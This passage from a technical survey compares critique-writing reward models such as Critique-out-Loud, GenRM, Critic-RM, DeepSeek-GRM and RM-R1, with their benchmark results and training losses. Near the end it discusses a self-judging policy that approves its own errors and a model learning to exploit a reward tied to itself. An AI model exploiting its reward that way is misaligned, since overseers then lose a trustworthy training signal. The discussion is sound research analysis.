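The training results are promising but small in scale. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger puzzles. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding feedback from a teacher with a critique gained 5.5 points, and feedback from a teacher with the correct solution gained 5.8. Using both gave 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques. The 5.8-point gain is hard to reconcile with the finding that the correct solution produces almost no reaction at errors. That feedback may help in a way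 the error test doesn't measure.

Weak critics invented flaws here too. In one example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model listed five errors in its own solution and described each as correct. Its critiques quoted something within five sentences of a real error in only 20% of the wrong puzzle solutions, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2. The instructions probably encouraged invented flaws, since they told the critic that the answer was wrong and that it was better to list several possible errors than to miss the true one. Because every critic also saw the correct solution, these experiments don't measure how often a critic would find fault with a sound solution.

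## Critique-out-Loud and GenRM, which write a critique before they score

Several reward models from 2024 write a critique of an answer and then use it to score that answer, unlike CriticGPT and CTRL's critic, which write critiques for others to use.

A scalar reward model has to do all its checking in a single pass through the answer. In one GSM8K problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find what percentage of her time she spent editing. One wrong solution correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. To catch the mistake, a checker has to notice that the 90 is in minutes, convert it to 1.5 hours, redo the division to get 20%, and compare that with 12%. A model that writes a critique can take these steps one at a time and use each result in the next.

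*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes an early version of the idea, in which other language models wrote the critiques and a scalar reward model read them along with the answer. Without critiques, a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 75.0%, but critiques by a small Llama 2 model lowered it to 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. This design needs a second model to critique every answer, even after training.

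### How Critique-out-Loud learns to use its own critiques

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) has the reward model write the critiques itself. The model keeps the output layer that predicts the next token and adds a second that returns a number. It writes a critique of a single answer, and the second layer then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique. Liu and colleagues classify such models as generative reward models with scalar outputs.

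A much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, supplied the training data. It chose the better of two answers to each question and wrote a critique of each answer. Training then had three steps:

1. The reward model learned to imitate the large model's critiques.
2. It wrote its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replaced the large model's.
3. The team trained the whole model, including the new scoring layer, on the answers and the new critiques.

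The loss in the third step is

loss = −log σ(r(better answer, its critique) − r(worse answer, its critique)) + λ × critique loss.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that each score now depends on a critique as well as an answer. The critique loss is the standard next-token prediction loss on the critiques. It preserves the model's ability to write critiques while the model is trained to score.

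On RewardBench, Critique-out-Loud had higher average accuracy than a plain scalar model of the same size, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. In the chat and safety categories, the 8-billion-parameter version also beat the plain 70-billion-parameter model.

The gains in best-of-16 selection were smaller. Ankner and colleagues measured how often the selected answers beat those of a stronger model, and Critique-out-Loud raised this win rate by 1.84 percentage points for the smaller reward model and 0.89 for the larger. The judge was the same 405-billion-parameter model that had picked the better answers for training, so the test measures how well the reward models learned that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

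### Whose critiques to train on

The second training step improves results even though it replaces a strong model's critiques with a weaker model's. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. This eliminated the smaller model's whole advantage over a plain scalar model and about half of the larger one's. In best-of-16 selection, the win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which left both sizes worse than a plain scalar model.

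The likely reason is that a scoring layer trained on the large model's critiques learns to rely on text of a quality it won't receive in use, when the reward model writes the critiques. Training on the reward model's own critiques teaches the layer how much weight to give them.

A reward model's written critique is sometimes unreliable. One RewardBench question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, but one solution contains a sign error and gives −1. In its critique of this solution, the 8-billion-parameter Critique-out-Loud model asked for more explanation of the quadratic formula but missed the sign error and accepted −1. It still scored the correct solution higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to only a 50.4% chance that the correct solution is better.

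The critique can't have given the scoring layer the location of the mistake. The layer also has access to the answer, so a correct ranking isn't evidence that the critique is correct.

Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques of the same answer helped only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points, and made no difference to best-of-N selection.

### GenRM and the probability of "Yes"

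*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes GenRM, a model with no scoring layer. GenRM reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction on solutions labelled right or wrong, so the supervision is pointwise.

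One version answers immediately. The other first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, which can differ each time. The team therefore sampled K critiques, usually 32, and averaged:

score = (1/K) × [p₁("Yes") + p₂("Yes") + … + p_K("Yes")],

where pᵢ is the probability after the i-th critique. Here is an example with K = 3, using the wrong solution to the problem about Carol and a correct one. The probabilities are invented.

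| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution (12%) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Correct solution (20%) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The third critique of the wrong solution misses the mix-up of minutes and hours, and the third critique of the correct solution raises a false objection. A reward model that wrote only those two critiques would choose the wrong solution, by 0.68 to 0.40, but the average scores rank the correct solution higher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GenRM's average score for this wrong solution was also about 0.25, while a scalar model scored it 0.84.

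For the maths problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote the critiques that GenRM learned from. It had a correct reference solution for comparison, and the team kept only critiques that reached the right verdict. Without the reference, this filter would be weak, because a critique that ends in a guess has a 50% chance of passing. The GenRM models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, judged grade-school problems better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did without such training.

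### GenRM against scalar verifiers

Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-N selection with GenRM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The policy scored 73% without any selection, so a scalar model might provide most of that gain too. College-level mathematics gives a more useful comparison. The policy scored 47.6% alone, 53.0% with a scalar reward model and 56.1% with GenRM. On three other sets of maths problems, from elementary school to abstract algebra, GenRM beat the scalar model by 0.5 to 3.5 points. All the reward models were trained only on grade-school problems, and GenRM's lead was larger on the harder sets.

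On MATH, GenRM matched the accuracy that the scalar model reached with 32 solutions per problem while using only about 5. But GenRM wrote 32 critiques of each solution, so saving about 27 solutions per problem required about 160 critiques.

The version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately was about as good as the scalar model, or slightly better. So most of the improvement came from the critiques, and little from replacing the scoring layer with a word. Averaging over critiques wasn't essential, since a single critique beat the scalar model on college mathematics.

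Part of the gain in both cases may come from richer training data rather than from reasoning before scoring. GenRM trained on critiques that explained where solutions went wrong, and the writer of those critiques had seen correct solutions. The scalar model learned only whether each solution was right. Critique-out-Loud also trained on a large model's critiques, which the plain model it was compared with never saw. A fairer test would use a model that learns from its own critiques.

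### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their model reads two answers together, writes a critique and names the better answer. Because it judges pairs directly, it can represent circular preferences. For reinforcement learning, they suggest comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer and using the log-odds that it beats the reference as the reward. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

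The model wrote several critiques of each training pair, each ending in a verdict. The team then used DPO to make critiques whose verdict matched the preference label more likely and the others less likely. They did not use a stronger teacher model.

In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names two and the other names three. The untrained model preferred the longer answer because it was more detailed, while the trained model preferred the one that followed the request.

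The team trained separate models on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each model on new pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, which differed from the training data.

| Model | UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
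| Untrained, with critiques | 67.8% | 75–78% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | 73–74% | Below 78.9% | About 94% | Below 50% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 73–74% | 78.9% | About 94% | 70.8% |
| Trained with critiques | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

On familiar data, the trained critiques brought no benefit over training on the preference labels alone, and on UltraInteract the critique-writing model was about 4 points worse than the others. Asking the untrained model to reason first did help, raising its accuracy on UltraFeedback from 52.3% to 67.8%, but label-only training raised it more.

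The results on unfamiliar data are more favourable. After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, while the critique-writing model got 87.2% right. The Bradley-Terry model may have learned some feature that marks good answers in UltraInteract but misleads elsewhere. The change of format explains part of the gap, because the model that gave only a verdict also scored well above the Bradley-Terry model. The 16.4-point difference between the last two rows is the fairest measure of what the critiques added.

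After training on UltraFeedback, the same difference was only 3.0 points. The critique-writing model took a majority vote over 32 critiques, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. With a single critique, the model would apparently have done no better than the one that only gave a verdict.

They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's critiques can work less well than training it on its own, as in Critique-out-Loud. A version trained to imitate only GPT-4's critiques scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, while versions trained on the small model's own critiques scored about 68% and 77%.

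### Critic-RM's filter

Many of a model's own critiques are poor. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to select the good ones without a stronger teacher, since the developer of the strongest model doesn't have one. Their system, Critic-RM, starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Like Critique-out-Loud, it writes a critique of one answer and then scores that answer with a separate layer.

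To make the training data, the untrained model wrote ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a grade from 1 to 10. The team kept a pair of answers only if the preferred answer's average grade was higher than the rejected one's. If the preferred answer averaged 7.1 and the rejected one 7.4, the team discarded the pair and all twenty critiques.

The same model then refined the remaining critiques. In one variant, it summarised the ten critiques of an answer, which tended to remove points found in only one or two of them. In the other, it graded the critiques, and the team kept the two with the highest grades.

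Seeing several critiques of the same answer helps a model learn to write them, but a scoring layer tends to overfit after one pass through the preference data. The team therefore trained only on writing critiques in the first pass and gradually shifted the weight to scoring in the second. Reversing this order made the reward model worse.

Yu and colleagues also trained a plain scalar model and their own version of Critique-out-Loud from the same starting model and preference pairs. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, with one critique per answer:

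| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, best two critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

Critic-RM leads the plain model by 3.2 or 4.1 points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 3.7% and 4.7%. Critique-out-Loud leads by only 1.2 points, compared with the 5.84 that Ankner and colleagues measured at the same model size. They had started from an earlier model without instruction training and used different data, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that critiques help less when the plain model is already good. HelpSteer3 and Nemotron 3 later made further comparisons on equal data possible.

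More than half of Critic-RM's improvement is in the safety category, which includes judging whether a refusal was right. Reasoning improves by only 0.9 and 2.6 points, although the argument for writing a critique first would lead us to expect the largest gains there. Critiques may help with safety by making the model consider what the user is really asking for, but the experiment doesn't test this.

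On CrossEval, a benchmark outside the training data, the plain model scored 70.1%, Critique-out-Loud 72.0% and Critic-RM 73.0% or 74.7%. The untrained Llama model, used as a judge of pairs, scored 71.8%. So on these unfamiliar tasks, plain preference training produced a slightly worse judge than no training, while Critic-RM scored slightly higher than the untrained model. This agrees with Mahan and colleagues' results.

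Critic-RM did clearly worse without the filter. But the filter checks whether the grades agree with people's preferences, so it can keep a critique that makes a false argument and still ends in a sensible grade. It also removes whole pairs, including any that people labelled carelessly, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner preference data.

Yu and colleagues tested the critiques separately, on a benchmark of reasoning problems. Critic-RM judged solutions more accurately in its critiques than the untrained model did, with an F1 score of about 88 compared with 81. When an 8-billion-parameter model used Critic-RM's critiques to revise its solutions, it got about 74% right, compared with 67% with the untrained model's critiques. So the training improved the critiques as well as the scores, even though it didn't reward critiques directly. DeepSeek-GRM later used reinforcement learning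 to train written judgements.

### The same computing time spent on majority voting

Comparisons at an equal number of solutions leave out the computing time needed to write critiques. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked what else a developer could do with that computing time. The simplest alternative is to generate more solutions and take a majority vote.

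They used one model for both solving and checking, so cost depends only on how much text it writes. If the cost of one solution is 1, then

cost = S × (1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. In the main experiment λ was 2, because critiques that go through a solution step by step tend to be longer than the solution. A single solution with 32 critiques therefore costs as much as 65 solutions. A budget of 256 pays for 256 votes, or for 28 solutions with 4 critiques each, or for only 3 solutions with 32 critiques each.

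The main experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 128 problems from MATH. Singhi and colleagues trained a version of it to write critiques in the style of GenRM, imitating GPT-4o. With 32 critiques per solution, it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, which makes critiques look efficient. At equal cost the result was the opposite:

- At low budgets, majority voting was more accurate. Written verification needed about 8 times as much computing to match it.
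- Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. At budgets well beyond that, written verification was more accurate.
- Beating the best result of majority voting by 3.8% took 128 times as much computing.

If voting's best result comes at 128 solutions, the last figure is close to the compute used in the experiment's largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 critiques each. The gain is at most about five of the 128 problems. Singhi and colleagues report the same overall pattern for other models, including a 70-billion-parameter one and one trained to reason at length.

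Written verification was most useful on hard problems, where it improved on majority voting by up to 30% in relative terms. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 10% of a policy's solutions reach the right answer and 30% agree on the same wrong one. Adding more votes makes voting more certain to select the wrong answer, but a good enough reward model can still pick out one of the correct solutions.

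For developers who do use critiques, the experiments suggest using most of any extra compute to generate more solutions. The best number of solutions grew 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the best number of critiques per solution. Zhang and colleagues also combined voting with verification by weighting each solution's vote by its score. On MATH, weighting by GenRM's scores required 2.5 times fewer solutions than weighting by a scalar model's scores to reach the same accuracy.

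This is a strong objection to using written critiques for problems with short final answers, unless the problems are hard and the compute budget is large. It doesn't apply to most chatbot requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, because no two responses are identical and so there is no most common answer to choose. For these requests, the alternative that takes less compute is a scalar reward model, which Singhi and colleagues didn't include in their comparison.

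The computation needed to write critiques is also a problem in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question for GRPO, so averaging over 32 critiques per answer would require 2,048 critiques per question. The experiments with Critique-out-Loud, GenRM and Critic-RM measured accuracy on pairs or selection among finished answers, so they don't show whether a policy trained on such scores would improve enough to justify the computation.

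## DeepSeek-GRM, a written judgement trained by reinforcement learning

Critique-out-Loud, GenRM and Critic-RM learned to write critiques by imitating examples. Imitation trains a model to produce text like the examples, but it doesn't directly train the model to reach the right verdict. In 2025 several groups switched to reinforcement learning. The reward model writes its own critique, ends with a verdict, and receives a reward when the verdict matches a known preference.

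Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek-GRM in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It is a general judge of this kind, meant for chat and safety as well as maths and code. It starts from Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

### Principles, critiques and scores

DeepSeek-GRM reads a question and one or more answers. It first writes principles for judging answers to that question, then critiques each answer against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For a letter of condolence, the principles might be warmth, brevity and tact, and two letters might score 8 and 5. The format works for any number of answers, whereas a judge that only picks the better of two can't grade a single answer.

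Before training the model, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the untrained Gemma model was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with selected ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the selected ones. But the selected principles had led GPT-4o to the right verdict on the same pairs, so they may partly reveal the answer. In a later test without this problem, GPT-4o scored 78.1% with principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM and 75.9% with its own.

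### The filtering stage and the reward

Training has two stages. The first teaches the model the format, using judgements by an earlier DeepSeek model. That model judged each set of answers three times, and the team discarded every judgement that did not give the best answer the highest score. If all three judgements were right, the team discarded the whole example as too easy.

On some hard examples, none of the three judgements was right, so the team also collected judgements with the best answer named in the prompt. Given the answer, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The team then trained Gemma to imitate the 186,000 judgements that passed the filter, along with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

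The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples. DeepSeek-GRM writes four judgements of each example, and a simple rule gives each judgement its reward:

reward = +1 if the best answer's score is higher than every other answer's, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B, and the four judgements score them as follows.

| Judgement | Score for A | Score for B | Reward |
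|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they are also the advantages. Training makes the first two judgements more likely and the last two less likely. The tie counts as a mistake, and a lead of one point gets the same reward as a lead of three. The rule therefore trains DeepSeek-GRM to give the best answer the highest score, but not to make the gaps between scores meaningful.

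The reward also does not depend on the quality of the principles or the critique, so a correct verdict earns the full reward even if the critique behind it is unsound. STEP-GRM tries to fix this.

Liu and colleagues gave no separate reward for correct formatting and instead relied on a fairly strong KL penalty to preserve the format. With weaker penalties, the model tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as RewardBench's chat questions.

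### Adding up repeated judgements

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, but DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles on each attempt, so combining several sampled judgements may give a better result. Liu and colleagues add up each answer's scores across the judgements, shuffling the order of the answers each time so that position doesn't matter. With 32 judgements, each answer's total ranges from 32 to 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10.

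Adding scores can give a different result from counting verdicts. Suppose three judgements give answers A and B scores of 7 and 6, 8 and 7, and 4 and 9. Two of the three favour A, but the totals are 19 for A and 22 for B. If the third judgement rests on a bad principle, that one bad judgement has reversed the result.

The team therefore trained a second model, the "meta" reward model, to recognise poor judgements by predicting whether each verdict is right. It scores all 32 judgements, and only the higher-scoring half count towards the totals. If it discarded the third judgement in the example, A would win by 15 to 13. The meta reward model is itself a scalar reward model, so DeepSeek-GRM's best results come from combining written judgements with the older design.

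### DeepSeek-GRM's benchmark scores

To compare methods fairly, Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model and a version of Critique-out-Loud from Gemma on compatible data. Two benchmarks in the table, PPE and RMB, are new here. PPE has one part based on people's preferences between chatbots and another based on tasks with checkable answers. RMB tests judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

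| Model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable tasks | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first stage only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
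| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM's overall average is only 1.3 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, and that lead may come from an error in the paper. One of its tables has apparently swapped the RewardBench figures of the Bradley-Terry model and another scalar baseline. The Bradley-Terry model's category scores average 87.1, which the paper reports as the other baseline's total, while that baseline's category scores average 81.7. If the category scores are correct, the Bradley-Terry model's overall average is 70.0, and DeepSeek-GRM needs repeated judgements to beat it.

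Scores also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-GRM, at 83.0% against 80.5%. On the harmlessness pairs, it scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1%. Critic-RM also improved most on safety. Perhaps a scalar model trained mainly on helpfulness learns to favour any answer that does what the user asked, while a model that writes principles first can use what it has already learned about harmful requests. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

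On tasks with checkable answers, the scalar Bradley-Terry model scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on every part of the benchmark. The largest gap was on Python programs, where DeepSeek-GRM chose the correct program 50.1% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 68.8%. This counts against the idea that a written critique helps most where a judge has to reason. DeepSeek-GRM's overall score on these tasks rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it also saw the correct answer, so it could compare an answer with a reference but often couldn't work out the correct answer itself.

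### What sampling and reinforcement learning added

The reported gain of 4.9 points from using 32 judgements with the meta reward model is measured against one randomly sampled judgement, which scores 67.9. DeepSeek-GRM scores 69.9 when it writes a single judgement by always choosing the most probable next token, so the practical gain is 2.9 points, more than half of which comes from the meta reward model.

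Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, barely changed the score of a single sampled judgement, from 67.8 to 67.9. The score for eight judgements added together rose more, from 69.3 to 70.6. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the judgements more useful in combination, perhaps because their errors differed more. Without the filtered judgements from the first stage, it still raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7. Removing the principles lowered the score by 2.4 points.

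Liu and colleagues argue that sampling more judgements can be a better use of computing power than building a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 with 32 judgements, while a version based on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4 with one. Using the meta reward model, the smaller model scored 89.8 with only eight judgements.

The comparison favours the smaller model, because the larger one, DeepSeek-V3, received no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 filtered judgements. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 32 judgements by the smaller model take roughly 23 times as much computing as one of the same length by DeepSeek-V3. The result therefore shows that sampling can make up for a smaller model, but not that it takes less computing.

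The computation required is also the main obstacle to using DeepSeek-GRM for its intended purpose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative reward models are much slower than scalar ones of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running the judgements in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation. Liu and colleagues leave training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, so all of this evidence comes from benchmarks.

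### RM-R1 and J1

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, first trained their reward model to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each explaining a known preference. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 or −1. RM-R1 always compares two answers and names the better one, without scoring them. It first classifies the question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria. Solving the problem first may help with DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on checkable tasks. On the maths part of RM-Bench, the best 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.8%, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. That version started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so the judging method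 doesn't account for all of the improvement. On RewardBench, the best scalar model still led, with 95.1% against 91.4% for the best RM-R1 model.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns questions, with or without checkable answers, into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. The pairwise version of J1 reads two answers together and chooses one. The pointwise version reads a single answer, reasons about it and scores it, and training rewards it when the preferred answer scores higher than the other. DeepSeek-GRM also scores each answer, but it normally reads the competing answers together. Pointwise J1 reads each answer alone, so their order can't influence it. In training, J1 learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer for comparison and recheck whether an answer was correct. It outperformed o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

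### A Bradley-Terry loss for sampled reasoning

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 treat a preference as a question with a right answer. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards useful information, and it adapts the Bradley-Terry formula to models that reason before they score.

Their reward model reads one answer, writes some reasoning about it and, like GenRM, uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. That probability depends on the reasoning, but the preference data record only which answer people preferred. The model's overall score for an answer is therefore an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

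p = average of P("Yes" | answer, reasoning).

Let p_better and p_worse be these averages for the two answers in a pair. The probability of the recorded preference and the loss are then

P(better preferred to worse) = p_better / (p_better + p_worse)

loss = −log [p_better / (p_better + p_worse)].

This is Zermelo's formula for chess players, with the average probability of "Yes" as the player's strength. The averages are inside the logarithm, so calculating a separate loss for each piece of reasoning and averaging the losses gives a different result. Suppose the model writes one of two equally likely pieces of reasoning about the better answer, leading to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the worse answer always gets 0.3. The better answer's average is 0.5, so the preference has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the loss is 0.470. Averaging the two separate losses gives 0.837. Training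 on that average would penalise the model for variation in its reasoning as well as for misjudging the pair.

Feng and colleagues therefore work out the gradient of the correct loss, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights. Writing the loss as −log p_better + log(p_better + p_worse) and differentiating gives

gradient of loss = −[p_worse / (p_better + p_worse)] × (gradient of log p_better − gradient of log p_worse).

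The factor in square brackets is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong preference. In the example it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss weights pairs the same way.

The remaining step is to estimate the gradient of log p from a few samples. If n pieces of reasoning about an answer lead to probabilities p₁ to p_n, then

gradient of log p ≈ Σ wᵢ × [gradient of log P("Yes" | answer, reasoning i) + gradient of log P(reasoning i | answer)], where wᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p_n).

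The first term in the brackets changes the score the model gives after a particular piece of reasoning, and the second changes how likely the model is to write that reasoning. For the better answer in the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so training mostly reinforces the favourable reasoning. For the worse answer, the signs are reversed, so training discourages the reasoning that made it look good. In practice, the team updates the reasoning with GRPO, using these weights as the rewards.

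A right-or-wrong reward doesn't distinguish scores of 0.51 and 0.49 from scores of 0.99 and 0.01, because both sets of scores put the better answer first. It also gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every sampled verdict for a pair is wrong. Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization gives such a pair a large weight because the model's error on it is large. As the model improves on a pair, the weight shrinks, and training concentrates on other pairs.

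These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the largest of the four models tested. Guessing scores 50%.

| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, two answers together | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, one answer at a time | 58.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
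| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

The improvement over the plain Bradley-Terry model is the more convincing result. It held for all four models, and it depended on training the reasoning. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, training a plain Bradley-Terry model to read reasoning written in advance changed its accuracy by less than one point. Removing the factor in square brackets lowered accuracy on maths from 81.6% to 62.1%.

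The poor results for right-or-wrong rewards are less reliable. Feng and colleagues trained these models without any example judgements, while DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 both start with some. To check whether this explained the failure, they also tested the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, which scored only 55.0% on their maths pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the 70.2% that Chen and colleagues report for a model of this size on RM-Bench, where many questions also require reasoning. Different prompts may partly explain this, since Feng and colleagues left detailed instructions about criteria out of their pairwise prompt. They also didn't train any policies with their reward model.

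### DeepSeek-V4 and a policy that judges itself

DeepSeek has since used a generative reward model to train the preview version of DeepSeek-V4, one of its main models. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it no longer uses conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, it prepared training data guided by rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer, and a generative reward model evaluates the policy's output. Rules and test cases still supply the reward where a program can check the answer.

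This reward model is the policy itself, trained by reinforcement learning both to write answers and to judge them. DeepSeek claims that the policy's reasoning ability makes its scoring very robust, and that the method improves performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations. This is plausible, since a judge that can solve a problem can better check other solutions, and DeepSeek-GRM did worst where it lacked that ability. Because the policy and the judge are the same network, the judge also improves whenever the policy does.

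However, the report's account of this reward model includes no ablation, such as a comparison of DeepSeek-V4 with a version trained using a scalar reward model or a separate generative judge. DeepSeek's use of the method is good evidence that the company found it practical for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but much weaker evidence that written judgements produced a better policy, because the data, the rubrics and the rest of the training changed too.

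A policy that grades itself may approve its own mistakes. If it has wrongly learned that a tenant must give 30 days' notice, it will repeat the error in advice about a lease and then grade the advice as accurate. A separate reward model can have the same error, but it is less likely to share all of the policy's errors. Training could also make the judge more lenient, because the same weights determine both the answers and the scores. Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation used a fixed reward model, so they don't show whether a judge that changes along with the policy would be easier or harder to exploit.

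Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConsistRM* that when the reward depends closely on the model being trained, the model easily learns to exploit it and overfits to its own wrong labels. They are writing about judges trained without human labels, a more extreme case than DeepSeek-V4. They reduce the problem by combining the model's current votes on a pair with the labels it gave in earlier rounds. If the two cancel out, the pair earns no reward. They also give a small bonus to critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair.

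With these safeguards, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.5 on five benchmarks. The same model scored 71.7 when it learned from its own majority votes and 72.5 when it learned from human labels. So training a model on its own judgements doesn't always fail. But agreement with earlier judgements can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Liang and colleagues also trained only a judge, which had no answers of its own to favour. DeepSeek-V4's rubrics and human annotations provide an outside check, but its effectiveness depends on whether they cover the mistakes the policy tends to make.

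## StepWiser, a judge that reasons about each step

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 write judgements of whole answers, while most of the earlier models that judge single steps return only a number. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined step-wise supervision with written judgement. Its judge, StepWiser, reasons in writing about one step of a maths solution, then accepts or rejects the step. The team, mainly at Meta, used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and started both the policy and the judge from the same model.

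### Cutting the reasoning into chunks

Many step-wise methods start a new step at every blank line. Language models often put blank lines around an equation, so the equation and the words that introduce it become separate steps, and neither makes much sense alone.

Xiong and colleagues taught the policy to divide its own reasoning into self-contained "chunks". They first had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divide correct solutions, with instructions to give each chunk one purpose and start a new chunk when the purpose changed, for example from solving an equation to checking the answer. They then fine-tuned the policy on these divided solutions. The 7-billion-parameter policy went from 9.9 steps per solution to 6.8 chunks, and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 73.3%.

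Longer steps also mean less labeling work, because there are fewer of them. In the experiments with the smaller model, chunking reduced the number of steps from 5.5 million to 3.5 million and raised the trained judge's score on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, from 31.0 to 36.2.

### Labels based on the change in success rate

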